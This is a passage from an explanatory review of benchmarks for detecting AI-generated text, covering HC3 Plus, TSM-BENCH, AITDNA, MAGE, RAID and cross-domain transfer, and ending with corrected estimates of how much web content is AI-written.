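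ChatGPT summarised news articles, translated sentences and reworded questions from HC3. The human counterparts were the published summaries, human translations and original questions. The English summaries came from CNN, the Daily Mail and XSum. DetectGPT also uses XSum, but its code leaves out the one-sentence summaries.

A RoBERTa detector trained on HC3 caught 99% of ChatGPT's English answers but only 42% of its CNN and Daily Mail summaries. A similar detector caught 9% of its Chinese news summaries. Both labelled 99% of the human summaries correctly, so nearly all their errors on summaries were AI text labelled as human. On German sentences translated into English, the English detector made both kinds of error, catching only 46% of ChatGPT's translations and wrongly flagging about a third of the human ones.

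Su and colleagues then trained a new RoBERTa detector on the enlarged dataset. The table gives the accuracy of both detectors on the English test texts.

| Training data | Answers | Summaries | Paraphrases | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 99.4% | 58.5% | 83.0% | 57.8% |
| HC3 Plus | 98.8% | 99.2% | 96.5% | 71.4% |

The summaries in this dataset were therefore easy to detect once the detector had seen examples of them. Translations remained hard to detect, probably because the original sentence leaves a translator few choices. In one example, the human translator described the Philippines as "not taking part in the end of the world", and ChatGPT described it as "not participating" in it.

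The 99.2% for summaries may be partly due to spacing in the human summaries. In one of the paper's examples, about a range of clothes from McDonald's, the human summary consists of clipped phrases with a space before the full stop, as in "bed sheets and coats .", while ChatGPT's is an ordinary sentence. If that spacing is common in the human summaries, a detector could recognise many of them by it alone. Correcting the spacing and retraining the detector would test this.

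All the machine text in HC3 Plus comes from GPT-3.5, so its scores are a poor guide to how well detectors work on newer models. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) still uses the benchmark's summaries, translations and paraphrases to test whether a detector works when machine text keeps the meaning of a human source.

Summarising can also affect detection when a model wrote the original. Tang and colleagues tested CPD on machine drafts that a model had condensed, expanded or polished, using thresholds that flagged 5% of human texts. CPD detected 66% of the original drafts, 54% of the condensed ones, 45% of the polished ones and 99.9% of the expanded ones. Length probably explains part of the difference, but polishing lowered recall more than condensing.

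### Edits to Wikipedia

*TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) is based on surveys of how Wikipedia editors use language models. It contains 152,910 machine-generated texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese from six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models had four tasks: writing the opening paragraph of a section, continuing a paragraph a person had begun, writing a lead section that summarises an article, and making a biased passage neutral.

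The table shows how accurately four existing detectors classified human text and GPT-4o's text in English. For comparison, the first row uses articles written from only the request "Write a Wikipedia article about" a given title. Desklib and e5-small are supervised detectors, like RADAR.

| Task | Binoculars | RADAR | Desklib | e5-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article from a title | 97% | 92% | 93% | 98% |
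| Opening paragraph | 56% | 61% | 73% | 68% |
| Continuation | 47% | 58% | 67% | 68% |
| Summary | 58% | 54% | 72% | 70% |
| Neutral rewording | 53% | 55% | 55% | 56% |

Binoculars therefore drops from nearly perfect to close to the 50% that guessing would give. The change of task may not explain the whole drop, because the whole articles are probably also much longer than the other texts. Length also made a difference when Quaremba and colleagues trained the language model mDeBERTa to detect neutral rewordings. The model was 63% accurate on single English sentences and 81% accurate on paragraphs.

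The prompts also made the test harder. For opening paragraphs, the models received up to ten questions about the human paragraph, along with relevant retrieved passages. The team tried several prompts for each task and kept the one that scored best on automatic measures, most of which give higher scores to text that resembles the human version. The chosen prompt for opening paragraphs scored 0.25 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, while a minimal prompt scored 0.02. This method favours the machine texts that most resemble their human counterparts, although better prompts probably also produce better Wikipedia paragraphs. An editor who types a one-line request may get text that is easier to detect.

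Trained detectors did much better on most tasks. mDeBERTa's accuracy, averaged over the six generators, was 89% on English opening paragraphs, 86% on continuations and 90% on summaries. Quaremba and colleagues think summaries are relatively easy to detect because Wikipedia's lead sections have a distinctive style.

mDeBERTa's accuracy as a detector depended heavily on its training texts. When trained on whole articles that GPT-4o had written from a title, it was 100% accurate on other such articles but 50% accurate on a mixture of opening paragraphs and summaries. An analysis found that this detector relied on heading marks such as "==" and "#". A detector trained on the mixture was 91% accurate on similar texts and 93% accurate on the whole articles. The first detector's high score on whole articles therefore came at least partly from formatting that the short passages lacked.

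### Texts that people and models write together

In all these benchmarks, a model does its part in one step. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, instead recorded 99 people writing with a model. In a text editor, participants could ask the model to continue their text or revise a selected passage, then accept or reject the result. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

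The resulting dataset, AITDNA, has 362 essays and scientific texts, 95 of them written without a model. The team excluded texts into which a participant had pasted more than 60 characters from elsewhere, because a chatbot might have written the pasted part. The editor's log makes it possible to label every token in the final text as human, machine or mixed. A word that a person wrote and a model corrected, for example, is mixed.

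A benchmark that gives each text a single label needs a rule for combining these. Dycke and colleagues define the machine share of a text as

$$r = \frac{\text{number of machine tokens}}{\text{number of all tokens}}$$

and label the text "machine" if *r* is at least some minimum *τ*. Take an invented essay of 400 tokens. The student typed 180, a model added 160, and the model corrected another 60 in the student's own sentences. The machine share is 160/400, or 40%.

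| Minimum machine share (*τ*) | Label of the essay | What it means if a detector flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Machine | Correct detection |
| 30% | Machine | Correct detection |
| 50% | Human | False positive |

The essay and the detector's verdict are the same in every row. The label also depends on how the formula treats mixed tokens, which it doesn't count as machine tokens. If it did, the machine share would be 220/400, or 55%, and the essay would be labelled "machine" in the last row as well.

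The minimum share chosen can greatly change a detector's measured performance. Dycke and colleagues tested average log probability on six datasets with minimums from 10% to 90%, and scored it by F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Between 10% and 50%, the range they consider typical, F1 varied by 0.07 on AITDNA and by as much as 0.8 on SenDetEx, where most texts have a low machine share. The false positive rate fell as the minimum rose in these tests. A higher minimum doesn't necessarily raise this rate, because it also adds texts to the human class.

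The six datasets also mix human and machine writing in very different ways. The table gives averages per text.

| Dataset | How people or builders made the texts | Machine tokens | Switches between human and machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITDNA | People write and revise with a model | 51% | 23 |
| CoAuthor | People accept a model's continuations | 24% | 20 |
| SenDetEx | Builders insert model-written sentences | 31% | 14 |
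| BD | Builders alternate long passages | 66% | 3 |
| Mixset | A model revises a finished human text | 65% | 32 |
| DetectRL, polished texts | A model revises a finished human text | 64% | 50 |

AITDNA and CoAuthor come from recorded writing sessions, and the other four are synthetic. BD has far fewer switches than AITDNA, and DetectRL's polished texts have about twice as many. The counting method may explain part of this contrast. The synthetic sets have no editing log, so for sets such as Mixset the team compared the human original with the final version and inferred which words a model had changed. If a model rewrites a whole sentence but reuses five of the original words, those words count as human and add several switches.

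Mixset and DetectRL label all of these revised texts "machine", including some in which the comparison shows no machine tokens. The minimum share of machine tokens for that label is therefore effectively zero. If the minimum were 50%, about a third of the texts would change label.

At that minimum, Pangram reached an F1 of 0.93 on AITDNA and GPTZero 0.91. Their false positive rates of 15.5% and 11.5% look high, but may result from the definition. The published scores imply that about 148 texts counted as human, so the rates correspond to 23 and 17 texts. A model had contributed to around 53 of the 148, and all of the false positives could have come from those. Dycke and colleagues counted a "mixed" verdict as "machine", so a detector that correctly called a text with 40% machine tokens "mixed" would have been given a false positive.

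The open detectors did much worse. At their default thresholds, seven of the eight flagged at least 95% of the texts that counted as human. A better threshold would help some of them, such as a detector based on the average log rank of the tokens (AUROC 0.83), but not Fast-DetectGPT (AUROC 0.43).

Many real policies depend on what a writer asked the model to do, which a token count can't measure. To imitate a university rule that allows only language polishing, Dycke and colleagues used GPT-5.4 nano to classify whether the prompt behind each machine sentence asked for more than polishing. Its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators. Pangram's F1 was 0.85 when all mostly machine-written sentences counted as "machine", and 0.25 when only those that broke the rule did. The detector is given the finished text but not the prompts, so it has little information to separate permitted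 machine sentences from forbidden ones.

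## Whether results carry over to other domains, generators and real use

Researchers test whether a benchmark result carries over by keeping the detector and its threshold fixed while changing the domain (the kind of text), the generator, or both. For example, they might train a detector on ChatGPT's news articles and test it on ChatGPT's film reviews, Llama's news articles or Llama's film reviews. Keeping the threshold fixed shows how well the detector would work for a user who applied it to new material. If researchers instead choose a new threshold for that material, the test shows only whether the detector still ranks machine text above human text.

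If a detector trained on eight kinds of text does well on new examples of the same eight, it can handle a range of domains. To show that its performance transfers to other domains, it would have to do well on a ninth kind that wasn't in its training data.

### MAGE and its eight settings

*MAGE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests both. Its human texts come from ten datasets, including XSum and WritingPrompts, and cover seven writing tasks. Twenty-seven models, including LLaMA and GPT-3.5, wrote the machine texts by continuing 30 words of a human text. OpenAI's models also wrote from a topic, either alone or with the place of publication, such as BBC News. The collection has about 448,000 texts, including extra human texts added for balance.

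The table shows the results for Longformer, a supervised detector similar to RoBERTa that can process longer texts.

| Test texts | What the setting tests | Recall | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domain, one generator | Breadth | 95.9% | 2.7% | 0.99 |
| All domains, one family of generators | Breadth | 96.9% | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| One domain, all generators | Breadth | 97.2% | 10.2% | 0.99 |
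| All domains, all generators | Breadth | 98.3% | 17.2% | 0.99 |
| A new family of generators | Transfer | 89.9% | 16.7% | 0.95 |
| A new domain | Transfer | 98.8% | 62.0% | 0.93 |
| Four new domains and GPT-4 | Transfer | 99.1% | 47.5% | 0.94 |
| The same, with paraphrases | Transfer | 81.7% | 47.8% | 0.75 |

On texts from a new domain, recall barely changed, but the false positive rate rose from 17% to 62%. AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.93, so the main problem was the threshold. Li and colleagues adjusted it using 0.1% of the data from the ten domains, which for one domain meant four texts. This lowered the false positive rate to 17% but also reduced recall to 81%. A few examples therefore removed many of the errors, but the detector still flagged about one human text in six, which is too many for use in schools.

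XSum, which consists of BBC news articles, was among the hardest domains. A Longformer that had not been trained on it classified only 55% of its texts correctly, compared with 80% for WritingPrompts and 84% for scientific writing. Li and colleagues suggest that the human texts in the hardest domains are unusually predictable, which makes them look machine-written. BBC news can therefore be difficult for a supervised detector that was not trained on it, even though zero-shot detectors scored 0.99 on it in 2023.

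New generators were less of a problem, except for OpenAI's models and Google's FLAN-T5. Longformer detected at least 95% of the text from each of the other five model families, but 82% of the text from FLAN-T5 and 78% from OpenAI's models. The figure for OpenAI's models fell to 67% when the prompt named the place of publication.

The four new domains in the GPT-4 test are PubMedQA, news, dialogues and film reviews. Adjusting the threshold cut the false positive rate on this test from 47.5% to 11%, with a recall of 84%.

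### M4, RAID and the 2025 competition

M4, a benchmark from 2023, has about 122,000 texts from several domains and generators. Unlike MAGE, it also covers several languages. M4's arXiv abstracts contain the formatting shortcuts described earlier, so any transfer result that includes these abstracts needs a check for those shortcuts first.

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, concentrated on detectors not trained on the benchmark. They took roughly 2,000 human texts from each of eight domains: abstracts, recipes, books, news, Reddit posts, reviews, poems and Wikipedia articles. Eleven models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, generated counterparts from little more than a title. The main part has 14,971 human texts and 509,014 machine texts. Copies altered with misspellings, look-alike letters and other changes bring the total to about 6.3 million. The effect of these changes varied greatly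 between detectors.

The table gives recall on the unaltered texts at a 5% false positive rate. MPT is an open base model.

| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on GPT-2 | 96% | 54% | 34% | 53% |
| GPTZero | 39% | 99% | 97% | 25% |
| Originality.ai | 99% | 98% | 90% | 58% |
| Binoculars | 69% | 100% | 92% | 45% |

The RoBERTa detector did best on text from the model whose output it was trained on. GPTZero showed the opposite pattern, and Dugan and colleagues infer that its developers trained it on newer chat models. Detection also varied by domain, with RADAR catching 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but 0.4% of its film reviews.

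Some of the gap between generators comes from sampling settings. For half of the texts by open models, the team used a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words. The penalty lowered recall by up to 38 percentage points. The commercial models did not offer the same setting, so ChatGPT's and GPT-4's texts were generated without it. MPT might look much easier to detect without the penalty.

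RAID also uses its own human texts to set each detector's threshold. This makes the comparison of recall fair, but it hides failures like Longformer's on MAGE, where the old threshold flagged most of the human texts in a new domain.

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on RAID. Earlier competitions, including one in 2024 that reused M4's data, had reserved whole domains and generators for the final test. This one held back only individual documents, to test whether a single detector could handle many known domains and generators at once. Nine teams entered 23 detectors. At a 5% false positive rate, the best entry, from the company Leidos, caught 99.4% of the unaltered machine texts, and Pangram's caught 99.3%. Binoculars, which had not been trained on RAID, caught 79.0%.

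The Leidos entry used a small, compressed version of RoBERTa, so a detector doesn't seem to need a large model to cover many domains and generators. But every domain and generator in the test was also in the training data, so the result is little evidence of how well the detector would work on new ones. The organisers also set a separate threshold for each domain, using 200 human texts, whereas someone checking a text of unknown origin would have to choose one threshold in advance.

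### A plain classifier against specialised detectors

Researchers who introduce a benchmark often introduce a new detector with it, and many compare that detector with OpenAI's 2019 RoBERTa detector, which was trained only on text from GPT-2. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a fairer comparison by training an ordinary RoBERTa on each benchmark's own data.

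| Benchmark | Measure | Specialised or best reported detector | Plain RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs: peer reviews by GPT-4o | Recall at 0.1% FPR | 63.5% | 100% |
| MIRAGE: five domains, 17 generators | AUROC | 0.934 | 0.963 |
| FAID: student theses and abstracts | Accuracy with three labels | 95.6% | 93.7% |
| MAGE: all domains, all generators | AUROC | 0.990 | 0.982 |

RoBERTa beat the specialised detectors on two benchmarks and came close on the others. The MIRAGE figure is for the large version of RoBERTa. The base version, which is the same size as the specialised detector, tied with that detector at 0.934. The result on peer reviews is less impressive than it looks, because the specialised detector there, Anchor, uses the training data only to set thresholds. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the reported progress came from access to the benchmark's training data.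 OpenAI's old detector scored only 0.51 on MIRAGE, so almost any detector trained on the right data would have looked like a major improvement over it.

Plain RoBERTa also failed in much the same way as Longformer. Shen and colleagues tested it on each of MAGE's ten domains in turn after training it on the other nine. Its average AUROC was 0.934, and it caught 59% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. When it was trained on all ten domains, its AUROC was 0.982 and it caught 80%. XSum was again the hardest domain or close to it, with an AUROC of 0.825 and 27% of machine texts caught. On WritingPrompts, the AUROC was 0.971 and it caught 55%.

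These recall figures assume that someone has reset the threshold for the new domain. Without a reset, RoBERTa gave 60% of the human texts a machine probability of at least 0.95. This is close to Longformer's false positive rate of 62%, so the problem isn't limited to one model. Users also can't assume that a verdict from such a detector is correct because its probability is very high.

Shen and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on one benchmark and tested it on the others. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate, again with the threshold set for the test data.

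| Trained on | Peer reviews | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

Detectors transfer better in some directions than in others. Those that had never trained on peer reviews still classified them fairly well, while a detector trained on peer reviews was nearly useless on MAGE. The detector trained on MIRAGE had a fairly good AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but a recall of 4%.

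Some of these losses may occur because the benchmarks define machine text differently. MAGE's training data pairs human writing with text that models generated directly, while FAID includes texts that people and models produced together, and MIRAGE includes human texts that a model polished or rewrote. A detector trained on MAGE has therefore seen no examples of polished human text labelled as machine text.

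Detectors need older training data as well as newer data. Those trained on the three other benchmarks had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.61 on MAGE, whose generators date from 2023 or earlier. OpenAI's 2019 detector did better, at 0.725. Shen and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's similarity to some of MAGE's older generators.

RoBERTa trained on MAGE, however, did very well on HC3, with an average AUROC of 0.988 and a recall of 90% at a 1% false positive rate. Its lowest recall, 82%, was on medical answers. The detector may have transferred well because the two benchmarks have so much in common. HC3's machine texts come from ChatGPT, and MAGE includes texts from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Both benchmarks also use answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum.

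Adding training data from other benchmarks did not consistently improve detection. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three benchmarks combined and tested them on the fourth. On MIRAGE, the best of these detectors had an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.828 for the best detector trained on a single benchmark. On FAID, combining benchmarks lowered the best AUROC from 0.920 to 0.828. On MAGE, the best detector trained on combined data reached only 0.610.

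A little data from the new domain helped somewhat more. The team adapted RoBERTa with ten human-written and ten machine-generated examples from each of MAGE's held-out domains, which raised average recall from 59% to 63%. Combining the adapted detector with the original raised it to 69%. They chose this combination method after trying several, so the gain could be a little smaller on other data.

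### How large the losses are

*Detecting the Machine* reports that every type of detector lost 5 to 30 AUROC points when tested on a different dataset, and *ARB* repeats this range. The detailed results are more varied. Baidya and colleagues trained each detector on one of two question-and-answer datasets and tested it on both. HC3 contains ChatGPT's answers, and the other dataset contains answers by the open model Mistral 7B to questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5).

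| Detector | HC3 to HC3 | HC3 to ELI5 | ELI5 to ELI5 | ELI5 to HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.953 | 0.889 |
| Classifier with over 60 style features | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.997 | 0.904 |
| Random forest with 22 features | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.962 | 0.634 |

RoBERTa lost only 2.5 and 3.4 points, while the random forest, a simpler classifier, lost 33 points in one direction. The published range therefore leaves out the best and worst cases.

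RoBERTa's AUROC fell only slightly, but its accuracy fell from 97% on HC3 to 80% on ELI5. It gave nearly all of Mistral's answers a very high score, so almost all of its mistakes must have been human answers that it labelled as AI-generated. The published figures imply that its false positive rate was about 6% on HC3 and 41% on ELI5, and that DeBERTa's was about 85% on ELI5.

A change of dataset can also make a detector miss machine text rather than falsely flag human text. On ELI5, the classifier with over 60 style features gave human answers an average score of 0.07 and Mistral's answers 0.50, which suggests that it flagged few human answers but missed around half of the machine ones.

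Baidya and colleagues describe HC3 as formal and ELI5 as conversational, but 16,153 of HC3's 23,363 pairs come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. With so much shared source material, a change of subject seems unlikely to explain why RoBERTa's false positive rate rises from 6% to 41%. The two datasets may have processed the forum's posts differently, for example in their spacing or links. Repeating the test with both datasets formatted the same way would show how much of the increase comes from these differences.

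The paper also tests changing only the generator. Five open models answered HC3's questions, and RoBERTa, trained only on ChatGPT's answers, had AUROCs of 0.976 to 0.993 on the open models' answers.

FAID reports similar results. Plain RoBERTa was 94% accurate on familiar material, 93% on new generators and 73% on a new domain, essays for the English test IELTS. In these studies and in MAGE, a new domain lowered scores more than a new generator did.

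RAID seems to contradict this, since its detectors' performance varied enormously between generators. That variation probably comes from their training data. OpenAI's RoBERTa was trained on text from only one generator, GPT-2, while MAGE's Longformer was trained on six of the seven generator families and tested on the seventh. Training on several generators seems to help with new ones, though it can't fully explain the HC3 results, where RoBERTa was trained only on ChatGPT. Detectors still have more trouble with unfamiliar human writing than with new generators.

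Better features may help a little. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) adds hand-designed measures of writing style to a transformer. According to ARB, this improved transfer between domains, but the cases that still failed varied with the underlying model.

### Commercial detectors and newer generators

Commercial detectors have recently done much better than these research classifiers on unfamiliar human text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI-written text was online. Pangram 4 flagged two of the pages, while a smaller model that Pangram has released openly flagged 1,593, or 8%.

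Pangram 4 also missed fewer machine texts. In languages other than English, it caught 71% of them, compared with 36% for the open Pangram model and 15% for Binoculars. On RAID, the open model caught 72% of the machine texts. Pangram 4 missed 4% of those and 36% of the rest, so it must have caught about 87% overall.

This is lower than the 99.3% that Pangram's entry achieved in the RAID competition, but the competition allowed a 5% false positive rate. Visokay and colleagues used the product's own verdicts, which are much more cautious.

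It isn't clear that such results show transfer. Pangram doesn't publish its full training data, and its competition entry was trained on RAID, so a later version's good result on RAID may reflect the breadth of its training data rather than transfer. The old web pages are a stronger test because they cover so many kinds of writing that no developer could have collected them all. Commercial products also differ in how well their results carry over, as Originality.ai's results on fiction showed in the tests by Epoch AI and by Jabarian and Imas.

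Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on newer generators with AITDNA, which records people writing with models such as GPT-5.2. The open Pangram model flagged 94% of the texts written with a model's help, while Binoculars flagged 34%. On RAID's texts, which are older and fully machine-written, the two detectors scored almost the same, at 72% and 73%. The newer generators can't explain all of the gap on AITDNA, because its texts also contain human writing, and Binoculars often misses text that mixes human and machine writing.

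### Estimating how much of the web is AI-written

Some people use detectors to estimate how common AI-generated text is in a large collection, rather than to judge individual texts. Visokay and colleagues, for example, wanted to know what share of web pages contain text that a language model wrote or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They ran the open Pangram model on every page and Binoculars on the pages with English text.

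The share of pages that a detector flags isn't the answer, because it includes false positives and leaves out the machine texts that the detector missed. If *π* is the true share of AI pages, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate, the flagged share is

$$q = \pi R + (1-\pi)F$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$\pi = \frac{q-F}{R-F}$$

An estimate therefore needs good values for *R* and *F*, and both usually come from benchmarks. Visokay and colleagues set the open model's English threshold so that it flagged 1% of human texts in a benchmark. On pages from before 2022, the same threshold flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages. False positives also clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered some of them. The rate may be higher for bilingual pages because the team applied the English threshold to them even though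 they are partly in another language.

The table shows what would happen if someone trusted the benchmark's 1% figure. It assumes a recall of 72.5%, roughly what the open model achieved on English text, and hypothetical true shares of AI-generated text of 0% and 20%.

| Pages | Actual FPR | True AI share | Share flagged | Estimate if FPR were 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
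| English only | 4.5% | 20% | 18.1% | 23.9% |
| Bilingual | 28.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 38.5% |
| Bilingual | 28.5% | 20% | 37.3% | 50.8% |

The error is a few percentage points for English pages, but for bilingual pages it produces an estimated AI share of 38.5% when the true share is zero. A true rise of 20 points would also look like a rise of 12.

To avoid this, Visokay and colleagues used the old pages to measure false positives separately by language, length, type of website and how well connected the site is. They assume that the web contained negligible AI text before 2022. The Pangram 4 check supports this, because neither of the two pages it flagged was among the 1,593 that the open model flagged. If many of those 1,593 had been machine-written, Pangram 4, the stronger detector, should have caught some of them.

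Recall is harder to measure, because nobody knows which recent web pages are AI-written. The team used three labelled collections: RAID, a multilingual set, and EditLens, which has text by newer models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The open Pangram model had trained on part of EditLens, and leaving that collection out lowered the model's measured recall on fully machine-written English text from 89.9% to 72.5%. In the example with 18.1% of English pages flagged, using the higher figure with the correct false positive rate would give an estimate of 15.9% instead of 20%. Binoculars had not trained on any labelled data, so the team could keep EditLens when measuring its recall.

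With these corrections, the team estimates that about 24% of eligible web pages (those with at least 500 characters of main text) contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The estimate was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English.

The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but the estimate depends on how well the benchmarks represent AI text on the web. The open model's recall on English ranged from 66% to 100% across the collections it had not been trained on. In the same example, those two values would give AI shares of 22% and 14%. The team's statistical model combines the sources and the two detectors instead of relying on a single recall value. It assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently. Their mistakes were independent on human pages, but they tended to miss the same machine texts, which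 probably makes the estimate somewhat too low.

The estimate for other languages is the least certain. The open model caught only 36% of the machine texts in the multilingual benchmark, so the estimate counts each correctly flagged page as nearly three. The benchmark's machine texts come from models of about 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages that none of the team's validation sets cover. If the detector does better on today's non-English web pages than on the benchmark, the true share is below 17%, and the gap between English and other languages is wider than estimated.

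The pages from before 2022 show only how often the detector flagged human writing from that period. Human writing on the web may have changed since then, perhaps because people have picked up phrases from chatbots. Visokay and colleagues' model lets the error rates change over time, but no later set of pages is as certain to have been written by people.
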